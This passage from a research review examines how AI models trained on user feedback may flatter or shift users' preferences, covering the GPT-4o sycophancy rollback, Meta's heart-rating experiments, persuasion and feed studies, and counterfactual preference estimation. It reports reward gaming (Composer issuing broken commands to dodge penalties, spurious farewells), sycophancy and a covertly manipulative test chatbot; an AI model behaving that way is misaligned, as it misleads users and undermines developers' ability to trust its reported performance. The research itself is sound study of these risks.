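The tests missed the behaviour partly because they did not contain the cues that triggered it. Williams and colleagues concluded that developers need to inspect conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually cannot do. Averaging over all users can also hide large changes in a few of them. If an assistant greatly changes the preferences of 2% of its users and leaves the rest alone, the average change is a fiftieth of the change in those affected, and a penalty on the average would be correspondingly weak.

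### Ratings from real users

These 2024 experiments used small models that are now long outdated, and no real people rated the replies. Later evidence comes from widely used assistants and is mostly about the gaming of user feedback.

Meta's engineers compared three assistants that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. They ran an A/B test, assigning users at random to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages from the version with no weight on hearts. A moderate weight raised that rate by 9.7% and a heavier one by 28%, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful, but helpfulness scores fell by about 4% under the moderate weight and 16% under the heavier one.

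The most heavily optimised assistant also began to say goodbye too often. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation, so farewells were correlated with hearts in the training data. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the assistant said goodbye at every turn. It had learned a pattern in the ratings unrelated to changing anyone's preferences, as one would expect from a frozen reward model.

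OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a more serious case because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, much as the simulated therapist had. OpenAI had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

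OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions on the night of the 27th and began restoring the previous version the next day.

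OpenAI therefore relied on user approval twice, first as part of the reward and then to test the result. If a model has learned to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will appear as an improvement in a test that measures approval. OpenAI has since committed to including sycophancy evaluations in its release process and to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B test results look good. Its account does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, and it contains no evidence that the model had learned to alter users' preferences to improve later ratings.

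Some groups of raters seem to favour agreement more strongly than others. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. They subtracted how often people chose the less agreeable reply from how often they chose the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and much of it came from cases where the user was right.

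The datasets differed more when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies to rank models, the gap rose to 23.4 points. Among Community Alignment's recruited annotators, from five countries, it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for less agreeable replies. This fits the idea that users reward agreement with themselves more than outsiders do, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions. Small gaps may still matter, since *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into the reward and then into the trained model's behaviour.

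Thumbs-up data from Anthropic's Claude.ai suggest the same. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave above-average approval to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them, meaning to weaken their control in ways they would regret. It also found that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. The paper gives another possible explanation, that many people simply want to defer to an assistant. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether the user had that wish or would later take the rating back.

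Replacing users with an AI judge does not remove the pressure either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the instructions played down those values. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

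### Training on what users write back

Users write replies far more often than they give hearts. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% repeated an earlier request with a correction, clarification or other feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite its unsatisfactory replies using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. For requests without such feedback, they summarised the user's past conversations as a "persona" and had a reward model choose the best and worst of 64 possible replies for that person.

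Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a separate reward model. After the user responds, they calculate how likely the model would have been to write each part of its reply if it had known the response in advance. For the i-th token, a word or piece of a word, the training signal is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)],

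where yᵢ is the token, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the reply up to that point, x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and π is the probability the model assigns. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and tokens with a negative signal less likely. If a user who asked for a plain yes or no complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words receive a negative signal. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, and it improved on tests of general helpfulness and instruction-following without getting worse at mathematics or coding.

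Both studies trained mainly on logged conversations, so the model being trained could not influence the people who had written the messages. Such influence is possible when a model is trained on live use. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that updates a personal agent while it is in use, based on the user's corrections, repeated requests and explicit feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at the coding company Cursor, describes turning users' responses into rewards for the company's Composer model and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

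Composer also found ways around its reward. The engineers originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The simulated booking assistant had similarly avoided a bad score by steering users away from a booking that would fail.

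Jackson and colleagues corrected both problems and argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails them. This argument is fair for programming, where code either runs or doesn't and an edit that stays in a project is evidence beyond the user's mood. It is weaker for personal advice, where someone may be pleased with a bad answer for months. A fall in dissatisfied messages could mean that the advice has improved or that users have become easier to please.

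These methods also increasingly give a model information about its user, as the notes did in the therapy experiment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A different person's profile raised it too, so the effect was only partly a response to the particular user. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) warns that repeated learning of this kind may create a loop in which a model increasingly reinforces what a user already believes.

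Kleine Buening and colleagues show how quickly a model can adapt to a user. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, their model did better than its original version in more than 85% of comparisons. When they reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style. They regard this as useful adaptation, but caution that the method alone cannot distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. The training signal also does not show why a preference changed, so the model would adapt in the same way if its own replies had caused the change. The experiment could not test for such an effect because the researchers set and reversed the user's preferences themselves.

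## What has been observed in real users of feeds and chatbots

Researchers wrote the rule for how users changed in the simulated news feed, and they set the simulated users' preferences by hand in the work on chat assistants. Studies of real people need no such rule, but they don't all measure the same thing. Some record a change of belief, as when someone comes to think that a film is well made and decides to watch it. A change of preference would mean that the person comes to enjoy a kind of film they used to avoid. Neither change shows that a system earned reward by causing it. Showing that also requires knowing how the system was trained.

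Most of the large studies measure political attitudes, which are hard to classify as either beliefs or preferences. For example, support for a higher minimum wage is a preference between policies, but it may change solely because the person has learned something about wages and jobs.

### Feeds and political opinion

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built an imitation of YouTube with real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. In one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched, compared with two in the other group. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total,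 and sessions averaged 23 minutes.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for instance, they reduced the share of liberal videos by 12 percentage points. But they had little effect on opinions. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the differences were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. A further experiment, which used fixed sequences of increasingly extreme videos, did not change the overall conclusion.

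The opening video had more influence. Among moderates, the estimated effect of starting with a conservative video instead of a liberal one was two to three times the smallest effect of slant that the experiments could reliably detect. So videos can shift opinions within half an hour, but making the later recommendations more one-sided added little. Liu and colleagues could not rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, susceptible group. An effect on a group as small as the 2% of users who were susceptible in Williams and colleagues' simulation would hardly show in these averages.

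Longer changes to a real feed have had measurable effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer such posts for a week rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a feeling thermometer from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did.

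If colder feelings made people use X more, a system trained for engagement could be rewarded for causing them. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on visits, time spent, reposts or favourites in this experiment, but a week may be too short for a change in feelings to affect how much people use a platform, and a larger study might have detected a small effect. Hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate political posts. However, political posts as a whole attracted more than other posts, so ranking by engagement may still amplify the hostile ones.

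Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the algorithm X was using in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement and moved political views to the right. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

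Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the views of people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists, and a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss an effect that began when people first used it. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

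In this study, a working commercial algorithm both increased engagement and changed opinions, but that does not mean the change in opinions caused the increase in engagement. The algorithm favoured popular posts, with an average of 13,212 likes per post, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. People may have used X more because they enjoyed those posts, in which case the political shift was a side effect.

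### Choosing films and books

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) separates beliefs from preferences more clearly. It studied users of MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not show them. For each of more than 1,000 users, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site's algorithm ranked highest into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. Films in the second group appeared only in surveys that asked users how good they expected each film to be, which drew attention to the films without recommending them. The third group served as a control.

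Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Including a film in the surveys raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and making it available for recommendation raised it by 1.8 points. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. They could therefore choose differently without their tastes changing. Users also learned about similar films by watching one, which could lead them to watch more of the same kind. A record of their choices might look like a preference shift even if they had only become better informed.

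Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs that Amazon's book recommender had made preferences harder to change. The measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, starts from a user's revealed preference for a category of books in a given period:

c = Σ mⱼrⱼ

Here rⱼ is the user's rating of book j, from one to five stars, and mⱼ measures how well the book fits the category, from 0 to 1. The user's normal range is anything within two standard deviations of the recent average of c. A user's preference counts as changed when c goes from above this range to below it, and the barrier is the sum of the values of c in between. A thriller fan who rates many thrillers while losing interest therefore has a higher barrier than one who rates only a few.

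Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year among more than 50,000 users, or about 43% between 1998 and 2018, after adjusting for how many books each person had rated. But the measure requires so many ratings that it covers only very active users, and only those whose preferences crossed the whole range. Amazon's recommender also uses purchases and browsing, and ratings are a small part of its data. The study had no comparison group of readers without recommendations, so the rise could reflect changes in Amazon's customers or its stock. Rystrøm concludes that the study does not provide a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

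### What outsiders cannot observe

Amazon has better evidence than Rystrøm could obtain, including records of what people browsed and bought. Outside researchers have to work around such gaps, and each workaround has a drawback. Liu and colleagues could control recommendations only on their own imitation of YouTube. Piccardi and colleagues had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues mostly had to trust participants' own reports of which feed they had used. They also note that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

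Better records of what people saw would help to measure influence, but manipulation is harder to establish. Evans and Kasirzadeh define exploited tampering by comparing a recommender's policy with one trained where recommendations have no effect on users' interests. Outsiders can observe only the policy that the company released. To estimate the comparison policy, they would need the reward function, the training data and a way to remove the recommender's past influence from those data. Even the company may not be able to remove that influence.

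### Conversations meant to persuade

Chatbots are easier to study than feeds because researchers can write a model's instructions and keep the whole conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants' final agreement averaged 9.4 points higher than that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

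Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Telling them to use facts and evidence increased the effect by 27% compared with simply telling them to persuade, while adapting the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points. This suggests that much of the shift was in people's beliefs, since new information can change which policy someone supports without changing their values. However, an automated check rated about 19% of the models' factual claims as inaccurate.

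In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used newer models and a stricter comparison, in which the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two, AI raised agreement by 13.9 points more than the neutral chat, while elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

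The researchers contacted participants in the political experiments again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still distinguishable from zero. The effect of talking to a human was no longer distinguishable from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a fundraiser about 7 pence more. A donation is closer to a preference than agreement with a statement is. But Claude had instructions to explain what donations achieve, so it may have changed what people believed about the charity without changing how much they cared about its cause. About four and a half months later,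 neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

In most of these experiments, the models tried to persuade because the researchers told them to, and they were not rewarded for changing opinions. In a partial exception from the 2025 work, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the participant's opinion, then had the chatbot send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This made open-source models more persuasive by 2.32 points and commercial models by 0.63. It also slightly reduced the accuracy of the open-source models' claims.

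Selecting replies for their effect on opinions therefore works on real people. In this experiment, though, opinion change was the goal, whereas in user tampering it is a way to earn later clicks or ratings. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot trained to win approval would learn to change people's opinions to get it.

### Warning people during a conversation

People may not know that advice has a hidden purpose, though they usually know when someone is arguing for a policy. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful. For example, if someone asked about managing money, the chatbot might push them towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent seven to ten messages.

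For 238 participants, an interface called DISARM appeared after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and it labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant words, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. The other 250 people used the same chatbot without DISARM.

Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. People without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and people with warnings moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. Confidence in the final rating rose by about 11 points in both groups.

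Random assignment makes the difference between the groups fairly convincing, but the 15.3 points are a less reliable measure of the chatbot's influence. No group had an ordinary conversation for comparison. Participants also chose from topics on which they had given some of their lowest ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. The warnings may have led some people to guess the purpose of the study and report less change. Smith and colleagues took the second rating straight after the conversation, so the result does not show whether the protection lasts.

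DISARM also had information that a real product would lack. Before each reply, the chatbot planned which tactic to use, and the interface based its labels on that plan. A chatbot that had learned through training to influence people might have no explicit plan. When Smith and colleagues asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

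### One conversation and one session of a feed

| Study | Exposure | Comparison | Change at the end | Change at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One video session, 23 minutes | Balanced recommendations | Mostly undetectable, 0.03 to 0.05 out of 1 in two groups | None measured |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week of an altered X feed | Unaltered feed | About 2 degrees out of 100 | None measured |
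| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks of X's algorithm | Chronological feed | 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points on selected views | None measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One conversation, 9 minutes | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One conversation, about 14 minutes | Neutral conversation | 13.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
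| Smith and colleagues | One conversation, 7 to 10 messages | Same chatbot with warnings | 15.3 points without warnings, 3.3 with them | None measured |

On a 100-point scale, the largest effect of slanted recommendations in a video session would be 5 points, and most effects would be close to zero. A shorter political conversation with a chatbot moved people's stated opinions by 9 to 14 points. So a conversation designed to persuade changes stated opinions more than increasing the slant of recommendations in one session does.

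These results do not show that ordinary conversations with an assistant influence people more than ordinary feed use does. The political chatbots argued for the same statement that participants then rated, while the control groups heard no argument. In the video experiments, both groups watched partisan videos, and the researchers measured opinion by averaging answers to several questions. The comparison between conversations and written messages is fairer because the same model argued the case in both, but people spent longer on the conversations.

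Repeated use may matter more than a single session. The effect of a single conversation mostly faded within months. On X, the algorithm changed which accounts people followed, so it still affected what they saw after they switched it off. None of these chatbot experiments tracked people through weeks of conversation with the same assistant.

None of these studies tested whether an assistant trained on its users' approval changes their lasting tastes or values, or whether such changes lead to higher ratings later. Their control groups show only how people change on average without the system's influence, but a penalty on preference shifts would need an estimate of how a particular person would have changed without that influence.

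## Estimating how preferences would have moved

Nobody can observe how a particular person's preferences would have developed with a different recommender system, or with none. In their 2022 paper on feeds, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating this from records that recommender systems already keep. They want companies to use these estimates to check a new policy for unwanted preference shifts before releasing it to users.

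### From logged choices to simulated futures

For each user, the records contain the slates that earlier policies showed and the item the user picked from each. The method trains a model to estimate the user's preferences from these records, and scores each estimate by how well it predicts the user's next choice.

The model is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It reads a user's slates and choices up to step t and produces a belief about the preferences at the next step, uₜ₊₁. A belief here is a probability for each set of preferences the user might have. A choice model, which is an assumed formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each option, then turns the belief into a prediction about the next slate, sₜ₊₁:

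P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) · P(u | history)

The sum runs over all possible preferences u. Training adjusts the transformer so that this prediction gives a higher probability to the item the user picked. To predict choices well over many steps, the transformer has to learn how preferences respond to slates, even though the training data doesn't include users' preferences.

The trained model can then simulate a policy that no user has met:

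1. Give the model a user's real history and obtain a belief about the next preferences.
2. Draw a slate from the new policy.
3. Draw a choice from the probabilities that the belief and the choice model imply.
4. Add the slate and the choice to the history as if they had happened, and repeat from the first step until the chosen horizon.

Each run gives one possible future, so the method averages the beliefs from many runs, a technique called Monte Carlo estimation. If the runs start with an empty history, they simulate new users, and the average shows how a whole population's preferences would drift under the policy.

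### The choice model

Carroll and colleagues use the conditional logit formula, which is standard in economics. A user with preferences u picks item x from slate s with probability

P(x | s, u) = e^(β u·x) / Σ e^(β u·y),

where the sum runs over every item y on the slate. The number β sets how consistently the user picks the item with the highest value. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the best item nearly always wins. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that Meta uses to train its reward models.

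In the earlier example, a cooking video was worth 0.5 to a person and a political one 0.4. With β = 1, the person picks politics 48% of the time. Watching one political video raises the value of the next to 0.7, and the probability of picking politics rises to 55%. A single click therefore gives little evidence of a shift, even one large enough to change the best policy, and the model has to estimate it from many choices by many users.

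The formula also cannot separate stronger tastes from more consistent choices, because only the product of β and the values matters. Carroll and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every preference vector the same length and treating β as known.

The researchers consider some assumption of this kind almost necessary. Statistical methods such as the Baum–Welch algorithm can learn how a hidden state changes and how it produces behaviour at once. But according to the paper, that algorithm requires the state to change linearly and to have a known number of dimensions, and neither is likely to be true of people. Without a choice model, too many accounts of the hidden preferences would fit the same clicks. A company could predict behaviour without modelling preferences, but it would struggle to distinguish a user who has lost interest in cooking from one whose feed no longer offers cooking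 content.

Even if the choice model is correct, several beliefs may predict the same choices equally well. This caused no trouble in the paper's tests, where the transformer could only represent beliefs as a mixture of four bell-shaped curves. The assumption is also weaker than those in earlier simulations, such as Evans and Kasirzadeh's news feed, where the researchers specified the whole rule for how users change.

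### Forecasting and the counterfactual question

The procedure so far forecasts an existing user's future, starting from the preferences that earlier policies left them with. If those policies have already pushed the user to an extreme, the forecast misses that influence. A counterfactual estimate instead covers how the same user would have developed if another policy had served them from the beginning. Suppose someone liked cooking videos a year ago and now watches almost only politics. A forecast can estimate whether the taste for politics would fade under a new feed, while the counterfactual estimate concerns whether that taste would have arisen at all under another policy.

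To answer the counterfactual question, Carroll and colleagues train another model to work backwards. It reads a user's later slates and choices and produces a belief about the initial preferences, u₀. The method then corrects this belief for the user's very first choice:

P(u₀ | all choices) ∝ P(x₀ | s₀, u₀) · P(u₀ | later choices)

A third model takes this belief as an extra input and simulates the user forward from step 0 under the other policy. No log contains a true counterfactual, so the researchers train the model to reconstruct the choices users made under the old policy, given only the estimated starting point and the choices so far. The method relies on the model having learned how preferences respond to slates in general, not just to those the old policy tended to show.

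The backward step also loses information, because it recovers only the preferences from the user's initial state. The penalty on preference shifts requires the counterfactual estimate because it compares how a simulated user develops under the policy in training with how the same user would develop under a trusted policy.

### The test on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues simulated users so that they could check the estimates against the users' true preferences. They represented each user's preferences and each item's features as directions on a circle. An item is worth most to a user when the two directions match. The users' preferences start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

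The value of β varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. Users near a peak choose more predictably, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The two regions therefore attract preferences. Under random slates, most users drift towards 80 degrees, the nearer region, but a recommender that seeks engagement gets more of it by moving them to 270 degrees.

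The rule for how users change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. At each step, users tend to adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. They judge how much they would enjoy the coming items mostly by their current preferences (a weight of 0.9) and partly by the new ones (0.1). They also expect future slates to resemble the most common items on the last one, so a feed full of one subject makes them more likely to develop a taste for it. The estimator has no access to this rule.

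The data consisted of 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, with 7,500 for training and the rest for checking. In half of the trajectories, the recommender chose at random among slates that each concentrated on one type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80% of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues compared the estimates with exact inference, which uses the true rule of preference change and gives the best possible estimates from the same clicks. The transformer predicted the next preferences and choices almost as well. Its predictions remained close to exact inference when the method used wrong values of β, though larger errors in β made them worse. A company could notice such errors, because a worse choice model also predicted the observed clicks less well. Estimates of initial preferences were about as good as the forecasts.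 Counterfactual estimates were somewhat worse, probably because they combine uncertainty about initial preferences with a change of policy.

The model also reproduced the overall drift of 1,000 users under a purely random recommender, which had not generated any of the logs. This was a fairly easy case, since half the logs came from a recommender that was random most of the time. The estimates were too favourable for policies trained only to maximise engagement, though these policies still scored below the penalised ones. The test of a wrong choice model was also mild, because the researchers changed β but kept the logit form, so the simulated users still chose broadly as the method assumed.

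### Choices without a menu

The logit formula divides by a sum over everything on the slate, so it needs a list of the options that the user turned down. A person replying to an assistant can write anything, so no such list exists. A designer could invent one, but *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows the danger of getting it wrong. In the most extreme case, a system that is mistaken about a person's options takes their feedback to be the worst possible for what they really want, and so learns the opposite. Other mistakes do less harm, which suggests that designers could deliberately err in a safer direction. With an assistant, a user might accept a blunt answer because they don't realise they could ask for a gentler one. A system that assumes they knew would infer that they prefer bluntness.

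Showing several replies side by side is the closest substitute for a slate. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries wrote prompts and chose among four replies, each from a different model. In a conditional logit analysis of their choices, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a person would choose a reply by 1.57. So the method's choice formula can work in conversation, as long as the interface offers several replies to choose from. ChatGPT's paired responses do this on a very large scale, but comparing replies interrupts the conversation, and few people would want to do it at every turn.

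Edits and regenerations show which of two versions a user prefers without the user being asked. A user who rewrites part of a draft prefers the new version to the original, and one who asks for another reply and keeps it prefers that reply to the first. But these signals depend on effort as well as preference, because people may leave a flawed draft alone when correcting it would take too long. Different measures of preference can also disagree. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people's stated judgements and their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, pointed to the same favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

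Another difficulty is that a reply may already have changed people's standards by the time they rate it, edit it or compare it side by side with another. A choice model for conversation would therefore need to separate what a user wanted beforehand from what they came to want because of the reply, which is what the estimator is supposed to measure.

It is also uncertain whether the logit form suits such choices. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested what happens when a system assumes logit choice by default but the person chooses differently. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrational behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person takes a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to consider, and the system infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. An estimator could make the same error with a user who rewards comforting replies and ignores their consequences.

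In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) constructed small errors in a model of human behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors about what the person wants. But they also found reasonable assumptions under which the error about what the person wants grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Under those assumptions, improving the choice model is worthwhile even if it never becomes exact.

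### Scoring every possible reply

A preference vector can score replies much as it scores items in a feed. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), a neural network turns a prompt x and a reply y into a list of scores, φ(x, y). User i has a list of weights, λᵢ, and the reply's value to that user is λᵢ·φ(x, y), the same dot product as in the feed. The method learns both lists from comparisons between pairs of replies and can then score replies nobody has seen.

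These weights describe a user at one time, whereas the estimator needs weights that can change. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) partly addresses this by representing each user with two vectors, one for stable preferences and one for the context of a session, and updating them from simple rewards during use. The tests used only simulated users.

A personal vector may also contain little information beyond what most users share. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that learned a separate representation of each person. People rated the pooled model 4.33 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the personal one only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. If individual differences have such a small effect on ratings, gradual change in one person will be hard to detect.

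Such a vector also describes preferences about replies, such as whether they should be long or warm. In a feed, the equivalent preferences are closer to preferences about content, since a person who likes cooking videos picks cooking videos. Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat healthily, could lose the wish to eat well while her taste in replies stayed the same. An estimator that tracked only her reply preferences would show no shift.

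### Logs from old assistants and replies from new ones

The simulated recommender varied its slates largely at random, so differences in users' later choices could reveal the effect of the slates. An assistant's logs also contain some useful variation. Companies release new versions, compare versions in A/B tests, and usually generate replies with some randomness, so two people who send the same message may get different answers.

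But an assistant's reply depends heavily on what the user has just written, which depends on events outside the conversation. Suppose people going through a divorce ask for advice about living alone, and later value their independence more. In the logs, advice about living alone would precede a taste for independence, even if the divorce caused both. Adjusting for the earlier messages helps only if they reveal the divorce. A recommender that shows random slates avoids this problem, because what it shows does not depend on events in the user's life.

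The estimator also needs data on the same person over time. Kirk and colleagues point out that most well-known public collections of chats, including WildChat and Chatbot Arena, lack stable user identifiers or detailed information about users. Developers can link conversations to accounts, so this limits them less than it limits outside researchers.

The people in the *PRISM-X* experiment are an exception, because two years earlier they had described how they wanted AI to behave. When they reread their statements, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. This stability is reassuring, but it gives an estimator few changes to learn from. The 92% figure may also overstate it, since agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing a new one and discovering that it differs.

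Estimating the effect of a new policy is also harder for language models than for recommenders. A new recommender mostly rearranges items from a catalogue that earlier recommenders also used, and in the simulation the policies under test could choose among only six types of slate. A new language model can write kinds of reply that no earlier model wrote. If some of those replies influence people in a new way, the old logs will contain hardly any examples of it, so the estimate will be least reliable for the replies where accuracy matters most.

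### Language models as simulated users

To simulate a conversation with a new assistant, the estimator also has to generate the user's messages. Language models are an obvious candidate for this, and researchers already use them to play users when testing assistants. Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details, values and stated preferences.

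The simulated users predicted averages well, recovering the broad ranking of the four models with a correlation of at least 0.98 between real and simulated scores. They were much worse at predicting individuals. Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings and is 1 for identical orders and, on average, 0 for random ones. When the simulator ranked the models from a person's real conversations, its agreement with that person was 0.22. This fell to 0.11 when the simulator also had to hold the conversations itself, as the estimator would require. People's own ratings and rankings agreed with each other at 0.57.

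When a model behaved more like a friend than a tool, real users tended to become friendlier towards it in their next message. Simulated users did not show this effect and were very friendly from the start, whatever the model did. A preference estimator built on simulated users like these would miss this form of influence, and its errors could grow as each simulated message became part of the history for the next.

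GPT-4o is an old model, but more capable models have not reliably solved the problem. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people who asked a customer-service agent to complete tasks such as changing a flight. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Simulated users were too cooperative, volunteered too much information at once and gave overly positive ratings. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training models on real users' messages as an alternative to asking an ordinary assistant to play the user.

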